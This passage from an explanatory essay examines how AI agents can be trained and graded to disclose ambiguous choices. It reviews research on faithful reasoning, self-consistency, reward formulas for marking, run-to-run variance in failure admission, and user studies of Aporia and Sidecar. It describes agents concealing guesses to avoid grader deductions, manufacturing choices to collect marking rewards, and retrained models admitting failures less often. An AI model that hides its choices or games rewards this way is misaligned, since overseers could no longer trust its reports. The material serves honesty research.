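The simulator might read an agent's statement, "The invitation mentions fiscal quarters, so I'll use August to October," and predict that the agent would have used July to September without the invitation.

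The training also penalises false admissions, because reasoning that attributes an answer to an irrelevant cue leads the simulator to the wrong prediction. Hase and Potts score the results with the geometric mean of two rates: the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies as influenced, and the share of uninfluenced answers that it identifies as uninfluenced. A model that always attributed its answers to the cue would get zero on the second rate and therefore zero overall.

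On logic questions, training raised this score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. On more varied changes to the questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points, and the improvement didn't carry over to cues against an answer. An agent's instructions resemble the varied questions more than a planted hint, so the 2-point gain may better indicate how much training would help agents.

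The method also trains the written reasoning directly. Unlike Google's accidental penalty on Gemini's reasoning, it encourages admissions, but a reviewer could no longer treat that reasoning as independent of the training to disclose. Developers could avoid this by applying the method to final reports instead.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue for a more general approach. Standard training scores each response separately, so it can miss a contradiction between two responses that each look fine alone. They propose a further term φ that scores related responses together. In one version, training maximises

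L(θ) + λ E[φ]

where L(θ) scores ordinary performance, E[φ] is the average consistency score, and λ sets how much consistency counts. For marks, φ could be 0 when the agent's description matches its behaviour and −1 when it doesn't.

This would penalise an agent that reports the fiscal quarter after using the calendar quarter. But consistency alone doesn't determine whether training changes the report or the query. An agent that always uses the calendar quarter and always reports doing so is also consistent, even if it never mentions the alternative. The developer still needs a reference list to teach the agent which points were open.

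### Rewards for marking and rewards for silence

Rewarding marks directly is harder than it looks. Suppose a correct mark earns *r* points, a false mark costs *c*, and a missed choice costs *m*. If the agent thinks there is a probability *p* that a point was open, its expected score is *pr* − (1 − *p*)*c* if it marks the point and −*pm* if it doesn't. Marking pays when

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *r* + *m*)

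| Correct mark earns | False mark costs | Missed choice costs | Marking pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 10% |

If false marks carry no penalty, the agent should mark everything it has the slightest doubt about, but with a penalty of 9 it should leave a point unmarked even when it is 80% sure the manager left that point open. The last row would suit the mailing list, where a missed choice does far more harm than an unnecessary line in the report.

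Other parts of the grading can undo a sensible balance. Suppose the grader deducts 3 points from the spreadsheet if the agent reports that it guessed the quarter, but wouldn't otherwise notice the guess. If a correct mark earns 1 point, the agent loses 2 points overall by marking the guess, so it scores higher by leaving it unmarked. Rewarding the number of correct marks also gives the agent a reason to create more choices, for instance by not opening the folder that would have settled the quarter. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* takes a safer approach to the related problem of rewarding questions. Its training method rewards questions for reducing uncertainty about the user's goal, not for fluent or polite wording.

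Ignoring disclosure during training carries a different risk, which is that models trained the same way can end up disclosing at very different rates. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, started with a small Qwen model that often admitted when it had failed an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it in 20 separate runs with the same procedure, rewarding it for solving the puzzles but not for honesty about failure. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%.

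Tiny differences in training can lead to very different disclosure rates. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered rounding errors but not the training objective, produced rates from 18.6% to 84.8%. In another test, the researchers saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times with different random samples. The final rates ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%, the widest spread in eight such tests.

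On average, the model's disclosure rate hardly changed across the main 20 runs, ending above the starting rate in half of them and below it in the other half. Training for results didn't consistently teach the model to hide failures, but whether disclosure rose or fell was largely due to chance. A developer who retrains an agent therefore can't assume that it will keep marking its choices just because its task scores hold up.

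Feng and colleagues then tested a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When the training examples gave no rule for using it, retrained models varied from using it 0% of the time to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. This suggests tying an agent's marks to clear triggers where possible. For example, "State the recipients whenever you send a file" gives the agent a clear trigger, while "state any important assumptions" requires it to decide which assumptions are important.

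The researchers also reduced the variation in disclosure by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers. This lowered task performance in the smallest models but slightly improved it in a set of 7-billion-parameter ones. The penalty can preserve a good reporting habit, but an agent that marks its choices badly before training needs to learn a better habit first. In these experiments, a program could check for failures. Whether a request left a point open is often less clear, so the way agents mark their choices could be at least as unstable.

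### What readers do with the choices

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand their programs better when an agent brings decisions to their attention. Their tool, Aporia, asks yes-or-no questions before coding begins, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their paper. It gives arguments for both answers, saves the user's decision in an editable list called the Decision Bank, and writes tests to check that the code follows that decision.

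Fourteen programmers each completed one task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, both running the same model. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules each program enforced. The code contradicted 4.7% of the rules they described when they had used Aporia and 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when they could open the PDF of any paper.

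Nine participants said Aporia had raised points they hadn't considered. It didn't significantly increase their reported workload, though four found some questions irrelevant. Seeing many questions at once had overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the researchers revealed five at a time. One participant showed a hint of the deference seen in the coin-flip trial, coming to trust the process because Aporia "kept lining up with things that I thought were appropriate". Such trust is reasonable while the questions are good, but it could make people more likely to accept a bad suggestion.

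In the Sidecar study, Pu and colleagues had 16 people build web apps or generate videos with and without the tool. The decision cards helped participants notice things they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work. Participants also spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it.

Unlike Aporia, Sidecar increased participants' mental workload. They welcomed some of the extra effort because they were thinking more about their task, but they also had to work out how each card related to what the agent was doing. Cards that appeared too often or covered steps too far ahead were a burden. Some of these cards contained suggestions for new features rather than reports of the agent's choices, so the study can't show how much work the marks alone would create.

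Both studies had few participants and let people respond before the work was finished. By contrast, a manager who reads a report the next morning has less context and fewer ways to change the outcome.
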